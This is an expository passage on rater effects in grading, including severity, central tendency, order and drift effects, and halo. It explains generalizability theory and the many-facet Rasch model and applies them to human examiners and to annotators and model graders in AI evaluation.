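Severity is a grader's steady tendency to give lower marks than others for the same work. According to Eckes (2017), in *Rater effects*, researchers generally consider it the most widespread and most harmful rater effect. Central tendency is the habit of giving marks near the middle of the scale. A grader-by-item interaction is a disagreement about one answer that the grader's overall severity doesn't explain.

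Suppose that senior examiners have set definitive marks for four answers, each out of 20, and that three graders then mark them.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitive mark | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 10 |
| Grader A | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 8 |
| Grader B | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 10 |
| Grader C | 4 | 12 | 8 | 16 | 10 |

Grader A is severe and gives each answer two marks too few, so adding two to each mark restores the definitive marks. Grader B shows central tendency. Each of B's marks is half as far from 10 as it should be, so doubling its distance from 10 corrects it. Grader C has the correct average and spread but wrongly ranks answer 2 above answer 3. Perhaps answer 2 is well written but lacks substance, and C cares more about style than the senior examiners do. No single adjustment to all of C's marks will fix this, because the error depends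 on the content of the answers.

The interaction for a mark is what remains after subtracting the definitive mark and the grader's average shift. For A's first mark this is 2 − 4 − (−2) = 0, and A's other three marks also give 0. C's marks give 0, +4, −4 and 0. B's give +3, +1, −1 and −3, so this method counts central tendency as an interaction, even though B ranks the answers perfectly.

The usual measures of agreement can be misleading here. C matches the definitive mark on two of the four answers and A and B on none, so C has the highest agreement rate. But C is the only one whose marks would mislead a board about which answer is better. Correlation with the definitive marks reflects this, at 0.8 for C and 1 for A and B, but it doesn't measure A's severity.

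### Dividing the variance

Real data rarely look this tidy, and often there are no definitive marks. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, estimates how much each source of disagreement contributes across a whole set of marks. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, explains it for language models that grade learners' English, and the reasoning is the same for people. If every grader marks every answer once, the variance divides into three parts:

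variance of marks = variance between answers + variance between graders + variance of the remainder

Developers and examiners want to measure the variance between answers. The variance between graders comes from differences in severity. The remaining variance combines lasting interactions between graders and answers with momentary errors.

Starch published all 100 of his instructors' marks, so it is possible to apply the method to them:

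| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 117 | 63% |
| Instructors (severity) | 27 | 14% |
| Interaction and momentary error | 43 | 23% |

On this calculation, severity accounts for 38% of the disagreement. More than half of that comes from one instructor, whose average was 13 points below the group's. One weak paper, which received marks ranging from 20 to 68, accounts for about 40% of the remaining disagreement.

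The theory gives two versions of reliability, depending on how people will use the marks. If one instructor marks every paper and only the order matters, severity doesn't affect the result, so reliability is 117 / (117 + 43), or 0.73. If the mark itself matters, as it does when there is a fixed pass mark, severity counts as error and reliability is 117 / (117 + 27 + 43), or 0.63. The lower figure also applies to a ranking when different candidates have different examiners, because a candidate with a harsh examiner can lose places.

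In some AI data, disagreement has a similar mix of causes, but much less of the variance comes from the differences developers want to measure. For *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated emojis that language models had produced for a set of sentences. Differences in severity between annotators accounted for 29.1% of the variance in the main analysis, annotator-by-item interactions for 22.9% and residual noise for 32.6%. Severity was therefore about a third of the disagreement, close to its share among Starch's instructors. Differences between the language models, which the benchmark was meant to measure, accounted for only 0.7% of the total variation in scores.

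The models' scores were so close that the choice of annotators could decide the winner. Leaving out each of the three annotators in turn changed the top model in two of the three cases, and Claude 3 Haiku ranged from first to last. If each annotator rated every model's output, severity can't explain this, because a harsh annotator would have lowered all the models' scores equally. The annotators must then have differed about which models were better.

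Severity can also hide differences that graders agree on. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026), annotators rated dialogues with systems that recommend things such as products or films. When the analysis ignored who had given each rating, the reliability of a single rating was zero for most of the qualities on the questionnaire. Differences between the dialogues appeared once the analysis accounted for some annotators being stricter than others.

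Generalizability theory can't detect an error that all graders share. Kishore shows this with simulated data in which three model graders reward longer answers more than human graders do. Because all three have the same bias, the calculation counts it as a real difference between answers, and reliability rises. The models' average scores still correlate at 0.88 with the human average. The bias appears only when Kishore compares the gap between model and human scores with the length of each answer.

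### The many-facet Rasch model

Generalizability theory estimates how much graders differ in severity as a group, but it doesn't correct anyone's marks. The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre developed in 1989 from the work of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, estimates a severity for each grader and adjusts the scores for it. Niu, Bradley and colleagues, in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, give the basic formula, here with simpler letters:

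log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = Q − D − S − T(k)

P(k) is the probability that a grader gives an answer the mark k on some criterion, and P(k − 1) is the probability of the mark just below. The terms on the right are:

- Q, the quality of the answer
- D, the difficulty of the criterion, since some criteria are harder to score well on than others
- S, the severity of the grader
- T(k), the threshold for mark k, which is how hard it is to get from the mark below up to this one

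Suppose Q is 1.5, D is 0.2 and T(k) is 0.3. For a grader of average severity, with S at 0, the right-hand side is 1. The odds of the higher mark over the lower are e to the power of 1, or about 2.7 to 1, so the grader has a 73% chance of giving the higher mark when the choice is between those two. For a harsh grader with S at 2, the right-hand side is −1 and the chance falls to 27%. The Bradley-Terry model uses the same curve for preference labels, but here an answer is compared with a standard instead of another answer.

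Software then finds the values of Q, D, S and T that best account for all the marks at once. An answer that got a 4 from a harsh grader can have a higher Q than one that got a 4 from a lenient grader.

The thresholds don't have to be evenly spaced. Niu and colleagues give the example of a three-point scale on which the step from "Needs Improvement" to "Satisfactory" may be larger or smaller than the step from "Satisfactory" to "Excellent". An average of raw marks treats the two steps as equal. Some versions of the model give each grader their own thresholds, which makes it possible to measure central tendency, the habit of avoiding the ends of the scale. The outer thresholds of a grader with this habit lie far apart, because only a terrible answer gets the lowest mark and only a superb one gets the highest.

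This works only if graders mark some of the same essays. Suppose Grader A marks 50 essays and gives them an average of 12, while Grader B marks 50 different essays and gives them an average of 10. B may be harsher, or B's essays may be worse. The formula can't distinguish these explanations, because raising B's severity by some amount predicts the same marks as lowering the quality of all B's essays by that amount. If they share some essays, the difference between their marks on those essays shows whether B is harsher. Graders can also be linked through a chain, with A and B sharing some essays and B and C sharing others, but the estimates are unstable if few essays are shared.

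Examination boards already have this overlap when they put the same seeds into many examiners' queues, but AI developers have to plan for it. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus is a good example. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), which describes and reuses the corpus, reports that 11,143 annotators worked on its 50,070 social media comments, far too many comments for each annotator to read them all. But 70 of the comments have more than 200 annotations each, and the corpus's creators used those comments as the foundation of the scale.

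### OpenAI's summaries after adjustment

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) claims that using the Rasch model can change which AI system ranks first. The paper applies the model to ratings from OpenAI's early work on summaries, in which 15 trained raters scored summaries of 639 news articles from 1 to 7 for coherence, factual accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly language models trained in different ways, but also human writers and a rule that copied an article's first three sentences.

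On the 371 summaries that at least two raters scored, weighted kappa ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy. Kappa was low partly because raters gave so many 7s. For factual accuracy, raters gave exactly the same score 68.5% of the time.

The raters seemed to differ in severity. Raters 4, 10 and 12 were mostly harsh, and raters 2, 6 and 8 were consistently lenient. Rater 10 also kept to the middle of the scale.

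T5, which had learned from example summaries, had the highest raw average of the language models. A model trained on human-written news summaries came second, and one trained with human feedback came third. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback came first and second, ahead of T5 and the human writers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish explain that severe raters, including rater 10, had scored the new leader. If they are right, a developer who relied on raw averages would have underrated the models trained with human feedback.

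The new ranking is much less certain than the finding that some raters were harsh. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted a model that allowed for uneven steps on the scale but had no terms for the raters. That alone moved the leading human-feedback model from third to second, so rater severity can't account for the whole change.

The overlap between raters is also a problem. Many summaries had only one rater, and the analysis relied partly on raters having scored several systems' summaries of the same article. But Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model for each system, so no model can link raters through their scores for other systems' summaries. Each model has only the summaries with two or more raters, about 20 on average, to connect as many as 15 raters.

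Adjusted scores from separate models also may not share a scale. A Rasch model has no natural zero, so the analyst has to choose one. Suppose two systems are equally good, but three harsh raters score the first and three lenient raters score the second. If each model sets the average severity of its own raters to zero, the first system will still get a lower adjusted score, because the first three raters' shared harshness will look like poor quality. If each model instead sets the average quality of its summaries to zero, all systems will get the same average score, however much they differ in quality. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe no anchor that would link the 19 scales. They tried a single model with the system as an extra term, but the data could not support it.

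It is also unclear how much distortion from rater severity there was to correct. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish report that most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. A harsh or lenient rater who does that shifts every system's average by the same amount, so the raw averages are already a fair comparison. But 6,312 ratings across 639 articles is only about ten per article, so many articles can't have had the full set. Severity could have distorted the ranking only to the extent that harsh raters scored some systems more often than others. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reasonably call the study a proof of concept.

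Fitting a single statistical model to the ratings of all the systems avoids the problem of separate scales, because every summary is scored on the same one. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, using eight people's ratings of 1,600 news summaries from 16 systems. Even after the model allowed for each summary's quality, each rater's severity and the difficulty of each criterion, the human ratings typically differed from its predictions by 0.89 points on a five-point scale.

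### Severity that depends on the question

Some of the remaining disagreement may come from severity that varies with what is being graded. The basic Rasch model gives each grader a single severity, which assumes that a harsh grader is equally harsh about grammar, facts and tone. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) reports a case where that assumption fails. Human reviewers scored recordings of an AI agent at work, in batches covering about two weeks each. Differences between batches, which include every change in the agent, explained 1.4% of the variance in scores. Adding the reviewer's identity raised this to 16.2%.

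The reviewers differed in severity when a question asked for a judgement of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, but hardly differed when it asked whether something had happened, such as the video freezing. Adjusting all of a harsh reviewer's scores by the same amount would therefore correct too little on questions of degree and introduce an error on the others.

Sachdeva and Boudol measured the same effect in language models by placing nine of them on a scale calibrated by people. Each model answered ten questions about every comment, ranging from whether it was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. All nine were more inclined than the median person to find signs of hatefulness. But a single severity figure for each model would have hidden differences between questions, because 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question departed significantly from the model's general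 level. The models were especially inclined to apply the overall label "hate speech", and were generally more reluctant than expected to find dehumanisation, violence or genocide.

The same study found a fault in how the models used the answer scale. For a scale to work properly, each step up should be harder to reach than the one before. On the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the thresholds between answers were out of order, which means that some of the middle answers were never the most likely choice for any comment. Yet the models agreed well with one another on the violence question, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another measure of agreement corrected for chance) of 0.758. People had had similar trouble with the genocide question, and the researchers who built the corpus merged its five possible answers into two to fix a problem that adjusting for severity could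 not have solved.

Niu and colleagues argue that agreement coefficients also miss such problems in AI safety ratings. According to their abstract, they used a Rasch analysis of DICES, a public dataset of safety ratings, and found differences in severity and problems with the rating scale. But their introduction uses a different example, in which three senior scientists rate 40 junior ones and some of the ratings are simulated. The paper is therefore more useful as a guide to the method than as evidence about safety raters.

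### Does the form of the task matter more than the answers?

All these models treat an answer's quality as fixed and graders as perceiving it with more or less error. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested whether graders disagree about the same answers when the format of the task changes. They had 33 computer science students judge 720 pairs of chatbot answers from Anthropic's public feedback data. Two students judged each pair, and each used two formats at different times. In one, they rated single answers from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both answers, chose the better one or neither, and indicated how much better it was. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, so students could weigh helpfulness, harmlessness and accuracy as they liked.

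Weighted kappa was 0.48 for the ratings and 0.43 for the preferences. A student's severity cancels out when the student compares two answers, so if severity had been the main cause of disagreement, students should have agreed more on preferences than on ratings. They didn't, which suggests that differing weights and uncertainty mattered more. This evidence is weak, though, because one kappa measures agreement on the quality of an answer and the other measures agreement on the difference between two answers, which may be small.

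The two formats also produced strong disagreement about largely different items. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two students differed by at least three points. The overlap between the ambiguous items in the two formats was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, where chance would give between 0.11 and 0.15. They concluded that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the individual answers. If so, a developer who deletes the "ambiguous" items from a dataset is deleting many that would not have been ambiguous in another format.

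But momentary error could produce a similar result. When Dsouza and Kovatchev turned each student's ratings into preferences, these matched the student's direct choice only 60% of the time. In most of the other cases the student had no preference in one of the formats, but in about 12% of all cases the student rated one answer higher and then chose the other, or the reverse. Students who were unsure about a pair could have changed their minds even if the format had made no difference. No student judged the same pair twice in the same format, so the study can't separate the effect of the format from ordinary inconsistency.

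## Order effects: how earlier work and position change a judgement

A grader's standard can depend on the order of the work as well as on the question. An examiner may give 13 to an essay that deserves 12 out of 20 because the essay before it was dreadful, which is called a contrast effect. Or the examiner may give it 11 because the previous essay got a low mark, which is called assimilation. Drift is a change in the examiner's standard over time, so the same essay might get 12 in the morning and 11 by late afternoon, whatever came just before it. A position effect occurs when a grader sees two pieces of work together and favours one because it comes first or is on the left.

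Contrast and assimilation push marks in opposite directions, so a study that finds no effect on average may have included some graders who show contrast and others who show assimilation, with the two effects cancelling out.

### Average work after good and bad work

Most of the evidence for contrast comes from experiments in which researchers place the same essay after different essays. Meadows and Billington (2005) describe several in *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability*. In 1975 Hales and Tokar had student teachers mark two average essays after either five good essays or five poor ones. The average essays got significantly lower marks after the good ones. In 1982 Daly and Dickson-Markman added two control groups, one that marked the essay on its own and one that marked it after essays of mixed quality, and again found that marks depended on the preceding work. Spear used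 real science reports and practising teachers, expecting more objective marking, but marks still shifted after just two reports of contrasting quality.

Hughes, Keeling and Tuck spent several years looking for ways to stop earlier essays from influencing the marks given to later ones. They found that the effect was strongest for average essays and weaker for clearly good or clearly poor ones. Markers who scored separate criteria were no less affected than those who gave a single overall mark. In 1983 they warned some markers about the effect and had others sort the essays into groups before grading them, but neither group did better than markers who knew nothing about it. In 1984 they tried providing model essays, which did not help either. Their evidence on whether practice helps is mixed. In some of their data the effect faded after a number of essays, but a block of good or poor essays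 had as much influence late in a series as early.

The best figures for the size of the effect come from medical training. In *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022) review three experiments in which assessors judged trainees' consultations. Contrast typically shifted scores by about 0.6 standard deviations. In one experiment it explained 24% of the variance in scores, more than the 18% explained by assessors' general harshness or leniency.

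Yet Yeates and colleagues found no contrast effect in a real clinical examination at Keele University. Examiners there scored live students and, in between, videos of other students. Some examiners happened to see a given video after strong students and others after weak ones, and their scores for it did not differ. The examiners had prompts written for each task and knew the correct diagnosis, so they had less need to judge each student against the previous one. Experiments also create starker contrasts than chance does. If a fifth of all essays are good, an essay in a random queue will follow five good ones about once in 3,000 times.

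In 2005 AQA, one of England's examination boards, told its examiners to mark one school at a time, so an average script from a strong school was likely to follow a run of strong ones. QCA, which then oversaw the national curriculum tests, noted that on-screen marking could split a school's scripts between markers, making it possible to test whether doing so reduced contrast effects.

### Marks that follow earlier marks

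Records of professional marking sometimes show the opposite pattern. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (2017) analyses 67,500 short English essays from a 2011 university entrance examination in China. Over five days, 88 raters marked them on a 20-point scale. A computer distributed the essays at random, so the quality of one essay did not predict the quality of the next. But raters gave higher marks when more of their previous nine marks had been in the top band (16 to 20).

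An essay's expected mark was 1.8 points higher after nine top-band marks than after none, or 40% of a standard deviation, though such runs made up only 0.2% of cases. In a more ordinary comparison, between four top-band marks and one, the difference was 0.6 points, or 13% of a standard deviation. The effect varied widely among the 88 raters. Seven showed no clear effect, while the most susceptible had an estimated effect of 4.5 points. Experienced raters, and those whose marks seldom needed a third opinion, were less affected. The paper also cites a 2011 study by Attali, who found that professional raters on a large standardised test showed assimilation, and that it weakened when more time passed between essays.

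These correlations don't prove that one mark influences the next. A rater who feels generous for an hour will give a run of high marks even if no mark affects another, and the analysis couldn't account for this because it treated each rater's severity as constant. The data could help to settle the question, because every essay had at least two raters. The second rater's marks for the preceding essays should predict the first rater's next mark if good essays raise the marks of those that follow, but not if the first rater was merely in a generous mood.

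The contrast experiments varied the quality of the earlier essays instead of using the rater's own earlier marks, and this difference in method may explain part of the conflict in results. It can't explain all of it, because Ramineni found contrast effects in the United States medical licensing examination in 2008 with a similar analysis of earlier marks. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* suggests that tired professionals who mark very similar essays work half automatically and so tend to repeat their previous marks, whereas novices with a handful of essays compare them deliberately.

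Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, build such dependence into the many-facet Rasch model. In the letters of the formula given earlier, they in effect replace the fixed severity S with:

severity now = S + r × Q(previous) + a random error

Q(previous) is the quality of the work the rater judged just before, and each rater has a separate value of r. A positive r means that the rater becomes harsher after good work, which is contrast, and a negative r means assimilation. In the earlier example, a grader of average severity had a 73% chance of giving the answer the higher of two neighbouring marks. If r is 0.3 and the random error is zero, the grader's severity rises by 0.6 after excellent work with a quality of 2, and the chance falls to 60%. After poor work with a quality of −2, the chance rises to 83%. The model estimates Q from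 all the raters' marks, so one rater's passing mood affects it less than it affects that rater's own last mark.

In the model, raters can also become better or worse at telling good work from bad as they go on, for example as they warm up and then tire. The model has no term for a rise or fall in general severity over the session, which most studies of drift look for.

### Standards that move during a session

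The largest study of grading order is *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias* (Pei, Wang and Li, 2023), from the University of Michigan. It used records from Canvas, the software many American universities use to collect and grade coursework. After allowing for students' earlier grades and backgrounds, the study found that the 50th to 60th pieces of work in a grader's queue scored 0.2 standard deviations lower than the first ten. The same pattern appeared when graders worked in a roughly random order.

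Canvas sorts students by surname unless the grader chooses otherwise. When graders follow that order, students whose surnames begin with A are graded eighth on average, and those whose surnames begin with Z are graded fortieth. Students late in the alphabet therefore lose marks repeatedly. The Hechinger Report puts the loss for surnames from U to Z at about 0.6 points on a 100-point scale. When some graders worked from Z to A, students with surnames early in the alphabet were at a disadvantage instead. Differences in the students' work would not easily explain that reversal.

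Falling marks could mean that graders get better at spotting mistakes. Pei and colleagues argue instead that grading gets worse, because students more often questioned grades given late in the queue, even after allowing for the grade itself. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers dated each grade by its most recent change. If a grader revised a grade after a complaint, the work was recorded as graded late, so some complaints may have caused the late position.

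The Keele examination provides a cleaner test, because different examiners saw the same videos at different points in their session. On a scale from 6 to 27, they gave an average of 19.9 points when a video came early and 18.6 when it came late. The difference is about a third of a standard deviation, and changes in the students can't explain it. But when Yeates and colleagues analysed all the live and video scores together, they found no steady trend.

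Drift doesn't have a reliable direction either. Yeates and colleagues cite three clinical examinations. In one, scores rose by 8.8% from the first station to the last. In another, they fell by about 3.3% between the first and last groups. The third showed no general trend. *Do Evaluations Rise With Experience?* reports an experiment in which readers' ratings of randomly ordered short stories became more positive over two weeks.

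*Changes in the severity of marking*, a 2009 report, examined checks on markers of England's national writing test for 14-year-olds. Most changes in average severity were not statistically significant. New markers began 0.9 marks too severe on the shorter task and became half a mark more lenient by the fifth check, so drift brought them closer to the correct standard. But the markers knew which pieces of work were checks and could lose their jobs over the results, so their ordinary marking may have drifted more.

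Individual graders can also change while the average stays the same. In a study that Meadows and Billington describe, Congdon and McQueen (2000) followed 16 examiners of writing for seven days and had them mark the first day's scripts again at the end. Ten of the 16 were significantly more severe or more lenient on the last day than on the first. Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater effects on essay scoring*, found that individual raters' accuracy varied significantly over time, with similar changes among novices, experienced raters and team leaders. The essay raters in Hoskens and Wilson (2001), *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, drifted towards the average severity while their leaders were receiving feedback on them. Pinot de Moira reported in 1999 that some examiners who looked lenient in early checks looked severe in later ones, possibly because they had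 overcorrected after feedback.

If an examiner's severity changes during marking, an exam board can't correct for it by adjusting every script by the same amount. Suppose an examiner is two marks too harsh on Monday and gradually becomes accurate by Friday. If the board estimates an average harshness of one mark and adds one mark to every script, Monday's scripts will still be one mark too low and Friday's will be one mark too high.

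Graders may also use more of the scale as they go. In 1960 Farrell and Gilbert looked at university scripts that examiners had marked in alphabetical order and found slightly more first-class and very low results in the second half of the alphabet. Unkelbach and Memmert (2014), in *Serial Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments*, describe a similar pattern among football referees, who show fewer yellow cards in the first 15 minutes of a match. Judges may avoid extreme verdicts until they have a sense of what the rest of the series will be like.

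### First and second place

Position effects are limited in ordinary marking because an examiner reads one script at a time. But an annotator who compares two chatbot answers always sees one of them first or on the left. Model graders are clearly vulnerable to position effects. Those tested in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) gave the same verdict only 64.8% of the time when the two answers were swapped.

People can show a strong position effect too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges chose the correct side of a debate 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The researchers balanced the speaking order, so the difference isn't due to the first side being right more often. But following a debate is a different task from reading two finished answers, so the effect on preference labels could be much smaller.

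In other recent data on people, the effect of position can't be separated from that of correctness. The human annotators in *PerSo* (2026) chose between two people trying to persuade someone, but the right choice came second in most of the cases they saw. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that people chose the first option on 38.2% of questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The researchers had left GPQA's correct answer in first place every time, so people who knew some of the answers would have produced the same result. On the paper's other tests, which had a random order, people chose the first option on 20.9% of questions, slightly below the 25% that chance would give with four options.

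### Which effects can reach AI feedback

An annotator who becomes harsher during the afternoon should still make the same choices when comparing two answers, because the harshness affects both equally. For the same reason, an unusually good pair should have little effect on the choice in the next pair.

Fatigue can still affect preferences by making annotators worse at telling answers apart. Suppose an alert annotator chooses the better of two answers 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 1. If tiredness halves the effective gap, the rate falls to 62%, and a reward model trained on those labels will underestimate the difference between the answers. Tired annotators might also start to prefer short answers. And an annotator who has chosen the left-hand answer five times in a row may feel that the right-hand one is due, which is a form of the gambler's fallacy.

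Contrast, assimilation and drift can all distort ratings on a scale. Suppose a HelpSteer2 annotator scores two answers, one deserving 3 and the other 2, and contrast pushes the second score 0.3 points away from the first. If the better answer comes first, the scores are 3 and 1.7. If it comes second, they are 2 and 3.3. The gap is 1.3 in both cases, so shuffling the answers will not restore the true gap of 1. Assimilation of the same strength would pull the second score toward the first and shrink the gap to 0.7 in either order. The better answer still scores higher, but anyone who uses the size of the gap will be misled.

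For people who rate chatbot answers, these effects are predictions from research on examiners, and their size is unknown. The nearest evidence comes from other tasks. Pei and colleagues cite a 2022 crowdsourcing experiment by Wang and Pananjady, in which the relation between an item's position and its rating differed from item to item. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, reviewers' scores hardly varied between two-week batches, so any drift the reviewers shared must have been small, unless changes in the agent offset it.

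### What random order can and cannot correct

Random order works well against position effects. Suppose answer A has a true score 0.5 higher than answer B's, and whichever answer comes first gets a bonus of 0.4. The logistic formula for preference labels then gives:

| Order | Apparent gap | Chance that the annotator chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 | 0.71 |
| B first | 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 | 0.52 |
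| Average of the two orders | | 0.62 |
| No position bonus | 0.5 | 0.62 |

If A always came first, a developer would estimate a gap of 0.9. With a random order, the average choice rate would be almost the same as with no bonus, and the developer would estimate a gap of 0.48.

The small loss occurs because the logistic curve flattens towards its ends, so the bonus adds less to A's chances when A is first than it takes away when B is first. The loss grows with the bonus. A bonus of 2 would give choice rates of 0.92 and 0.18, which average 0.55 and imply a gap of only 0.21. A developer who records the order can avoid the loss by converting each rate back into a gap before averaging. The gaps of 0.9 and 0.1 average exactly 0.5, and half their difference is the bonus, 0.4. This correction assumes the bonus is the same for both answers. If one model's long answers gained more from coming first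 than the other's short ones, part of the bias would remain.

Random order does less for an individual student. If Canvas shuffled its queues, as Pei and colleagues recommend, students with surnames late in the alphabet would no longer be graded near the end every time, but some students would still be graded late on each assignment. The effect of position evens out for a student only over many assignments, whereas a language model with thousands of answers in a shuffled queue gets a fair mixture of early and late places at once. A teacher with two graders can do better by having one work through the pile forwards and the other backwards. In a pile of 60, one grader then marks the first essay 1st and the other marks it 60th, the second essay is marked 2nd and 59th, and every essay has an average place of 30.5. If both graders drift at the same steady rate, the average mark contains the same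 amount of drift for every essay.

Neither method helps when graders judge different models at different times. Suppose annotators rate model A in January and model B in March. Both deserve an average of 3.8 out of 5, but the annotators have become 0.3 points stricter by March, so B gets 3.5. Shuffling the answers within each month doesn't change this, because A has no ratings from March and B has none from January. A position bonus cancels out because each model receives it about half the time, but the added strictness in March affects only B. Collecting more ratings this way would make the false difference look more certain.

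The developer could avoid the problem by having annotators rate both models in the same sessions. If A's ratings already exist, the developer can mix a random sample of A's old answers, unlabelled, into the March queue, as Congdon and McQueen did when they had examiners re-mark the first day's scripts. If those answers averaged 3.8 in January and 3.5 in March, annotators have become harsher by 0.3, and B's scores need 0.3 added. Developers need a similar check when they switch to a new version of a model grader between tests. Comparing each new model with the same old one removes the effect of changes in severity, but not of changes in taste. If annotators have come to prefer shorter answers since January, a concise model will win more often in March than it would have in January.

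## Halo effects: when one impression colours every score

Unlike order effects, which carry over from one piece of work to the next, a halo effect occurs within a grader's opinion of a single piece of work or person. The grader's judgement of one quality changes the scores they give for others. A teacher who enjoys an essay's opening may mark its grammar, evidence and structure more kindly than they deserve.

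The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920, in a study of ratings that American army officers had given their subordinates. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, gives his figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's ratings for intelligence correlated at 0.58 with his ratings for leadership, 0.64 with character and 0.51 with physique. A real link between intelligence and leadership is plausible, but intelligence should have little to do with physique, and that correlation was nearly as high. Thorndike thought such correlations were too high and too similar to reflect the men's actual qualities. He concluded that judges saw a man as generally good or generally inferior and let that feeling influence every rating.

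Researchers have since used the word "halo" for at least three things: a general impression that affects every score, one striking feature that affects the scores for others, and a failure to tell qualities apart. Suppose a chatbot's answer is friendly and neatly laid out but gets a date wrong. An annotator may rate its accuracy highly because they like the answer as a whole, because the neat layout suggests competence, or because they see no difference between "accurate" and "helpful" and give both the same score. All three make the scores too similar, but they call for different treatment. A clearer definition of accuracy would help the annotator who confuses it with helpfulness, but would do little for the one who trusts neat layouts.

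Balzer and Sulsky (1992), in *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research*, complained that the field had no agreed definition of halo. Researchers had no agreed way to measure it either. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, reviewed more than 20 articles on the quality of ratings and found four ways of measuring halo. One is based on how much a grader's scores for the same person vary across qualities, with less variation counted as more halo. By that measure, a teacher who gives an excellent essay 5 out of 5 on every criterion shows as much halo as possible, even if every 5 is correct.

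### Qualities that really go together

People who argue well often write well too, so a grader with perfect judgement would still give correlated scores for argument and style. Researchers call this real correlation "true halo". *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error* (Solomonson and Lance, 1997) contrasts it with halo error, the effect of a general impression on judgements of specific qualities. William Cooper made much the same distinction in a 1981 review, using the terms "true halo" and "illusory halo".

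The correlation between a grader's scores mixes the two, and random error makes it harder still to read. Suppose content and style each have a variance of 1 across a set of essays and truly correlate at 0.4. For each essay, a grader also forms a general impression that has nothing to do with its real quality. The impression adds the same amount to both scores and has a variance of 0.3. Momentary error adds a further 0.7 to the variance of each score, which makes 2 in all. The correlation between the grader's two scores is then:

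(0.4 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.35

That is lower than the true correlation of 0.4, even though the halo is substantial. An analyst who compared only the two figures would conclude that this grader separates content from style too sharply. Several studies reported such "negative halo". *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* reanalysed data from two of them and found support for the idea that ordinary inaccuracy can hide a real halo, as it does in this example.

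A second grader helps the analyst separate halo effects from a real link between content and style. If the analyst correlates the first grader's content scores with the second grader's style scores, neither grader's private impression can link the two, and the correlation falls from 0.35 to 0.4 / 2, or 0.20. The difference comes from those private impressions. But this comparison misses any impression that both graders share. If confident prose misleads both of them, it raises both correlations, and the analyst will mistake its effect for a real link between the qualities.

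One rater's scores for two traits can correlate more strongly than scores from different raters even without a halo effect. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) imagine a football player and a drama student who rate other men for likability and looks. The football player prefers heartiness and brawn, while the drama student prefers wit and a lean build. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men tend to be lean, each rater's two sets of scores will correlate even though neither judgement influenced the other. The football player's likability scores would not match the drama student's scores for looks, so someone comparing scores across raters would mistake their tastes for a halo effect.

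In 2007 Dennis, of Oxford Brookes University, used a statistical model to look for halo in the grades that pairs of independent graders gave to undergraduate projects. The graders were experts who graded while they read, but their grades still showed substantial halo. The halo was stronger between grades for the same section than between grades for different sections, so a single opinion of the whole project can't fully explain it. Supervisors who met the student regularly showed no more halo than the other graders. The more reliable graders showed less halo within sections but just as much between them.

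Some psychologists doubted that halo was worth measuring. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993), by Murphy, Jako and Anhalt, judges every part of the traditional view wrong or problematic. That view holds that halo is common, is the rater's error, inflates the correlations between scores, and does harm. The paper asks applied researchers to stop using halo indices as outcome measures. A laboratory study, *Rating Delay and Rating Outcomes in Laboratory-based Performance Evaluations*, likewise concludes that measures of rater "error" do not always indicate inaccurate ratings.

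Two experiments help to explain the doubts. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people rated sets of videotapes in which the real correlations between qualities varied widely. The correlations between their ratings differed reliably only when the real correlations were extremely far apart. Murphy and Anhalt (1992), in *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater*, found that a rater who showed strong halo on one set of performances often did not on another. The average stability coefficient was 0.20 when raters saw different behaviour and 0.18 when they also saw different people. Halo in that experiment was therefore not a steady habit of the rater, as severity is. If annotators are similar, a developer who dismissed those with the most halo in one batch would find that many of the rest showed strong halo in the next.

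The objection is strongest against studies that infer halo from correlations, such as Thorndike's, and much weaker against experiments that change the grader's impression but keep the work the same.

### The same instructor and the same essay

Nisbett and Wilson showed 118 students at the University of Michigan a filmed interview with a Belgian psychology instructor who spoke English with a marked accent. Half the students saw him answer questions warmly and talk about his students with respect. The other half saw him answer the same questions coldly. In that version he set weekly quizzes because he could not trust students to do the reading. On an eight-point scale, average liking for him was 5.48 among students who saw the warm version and 3.18 among those who saw the cold one.

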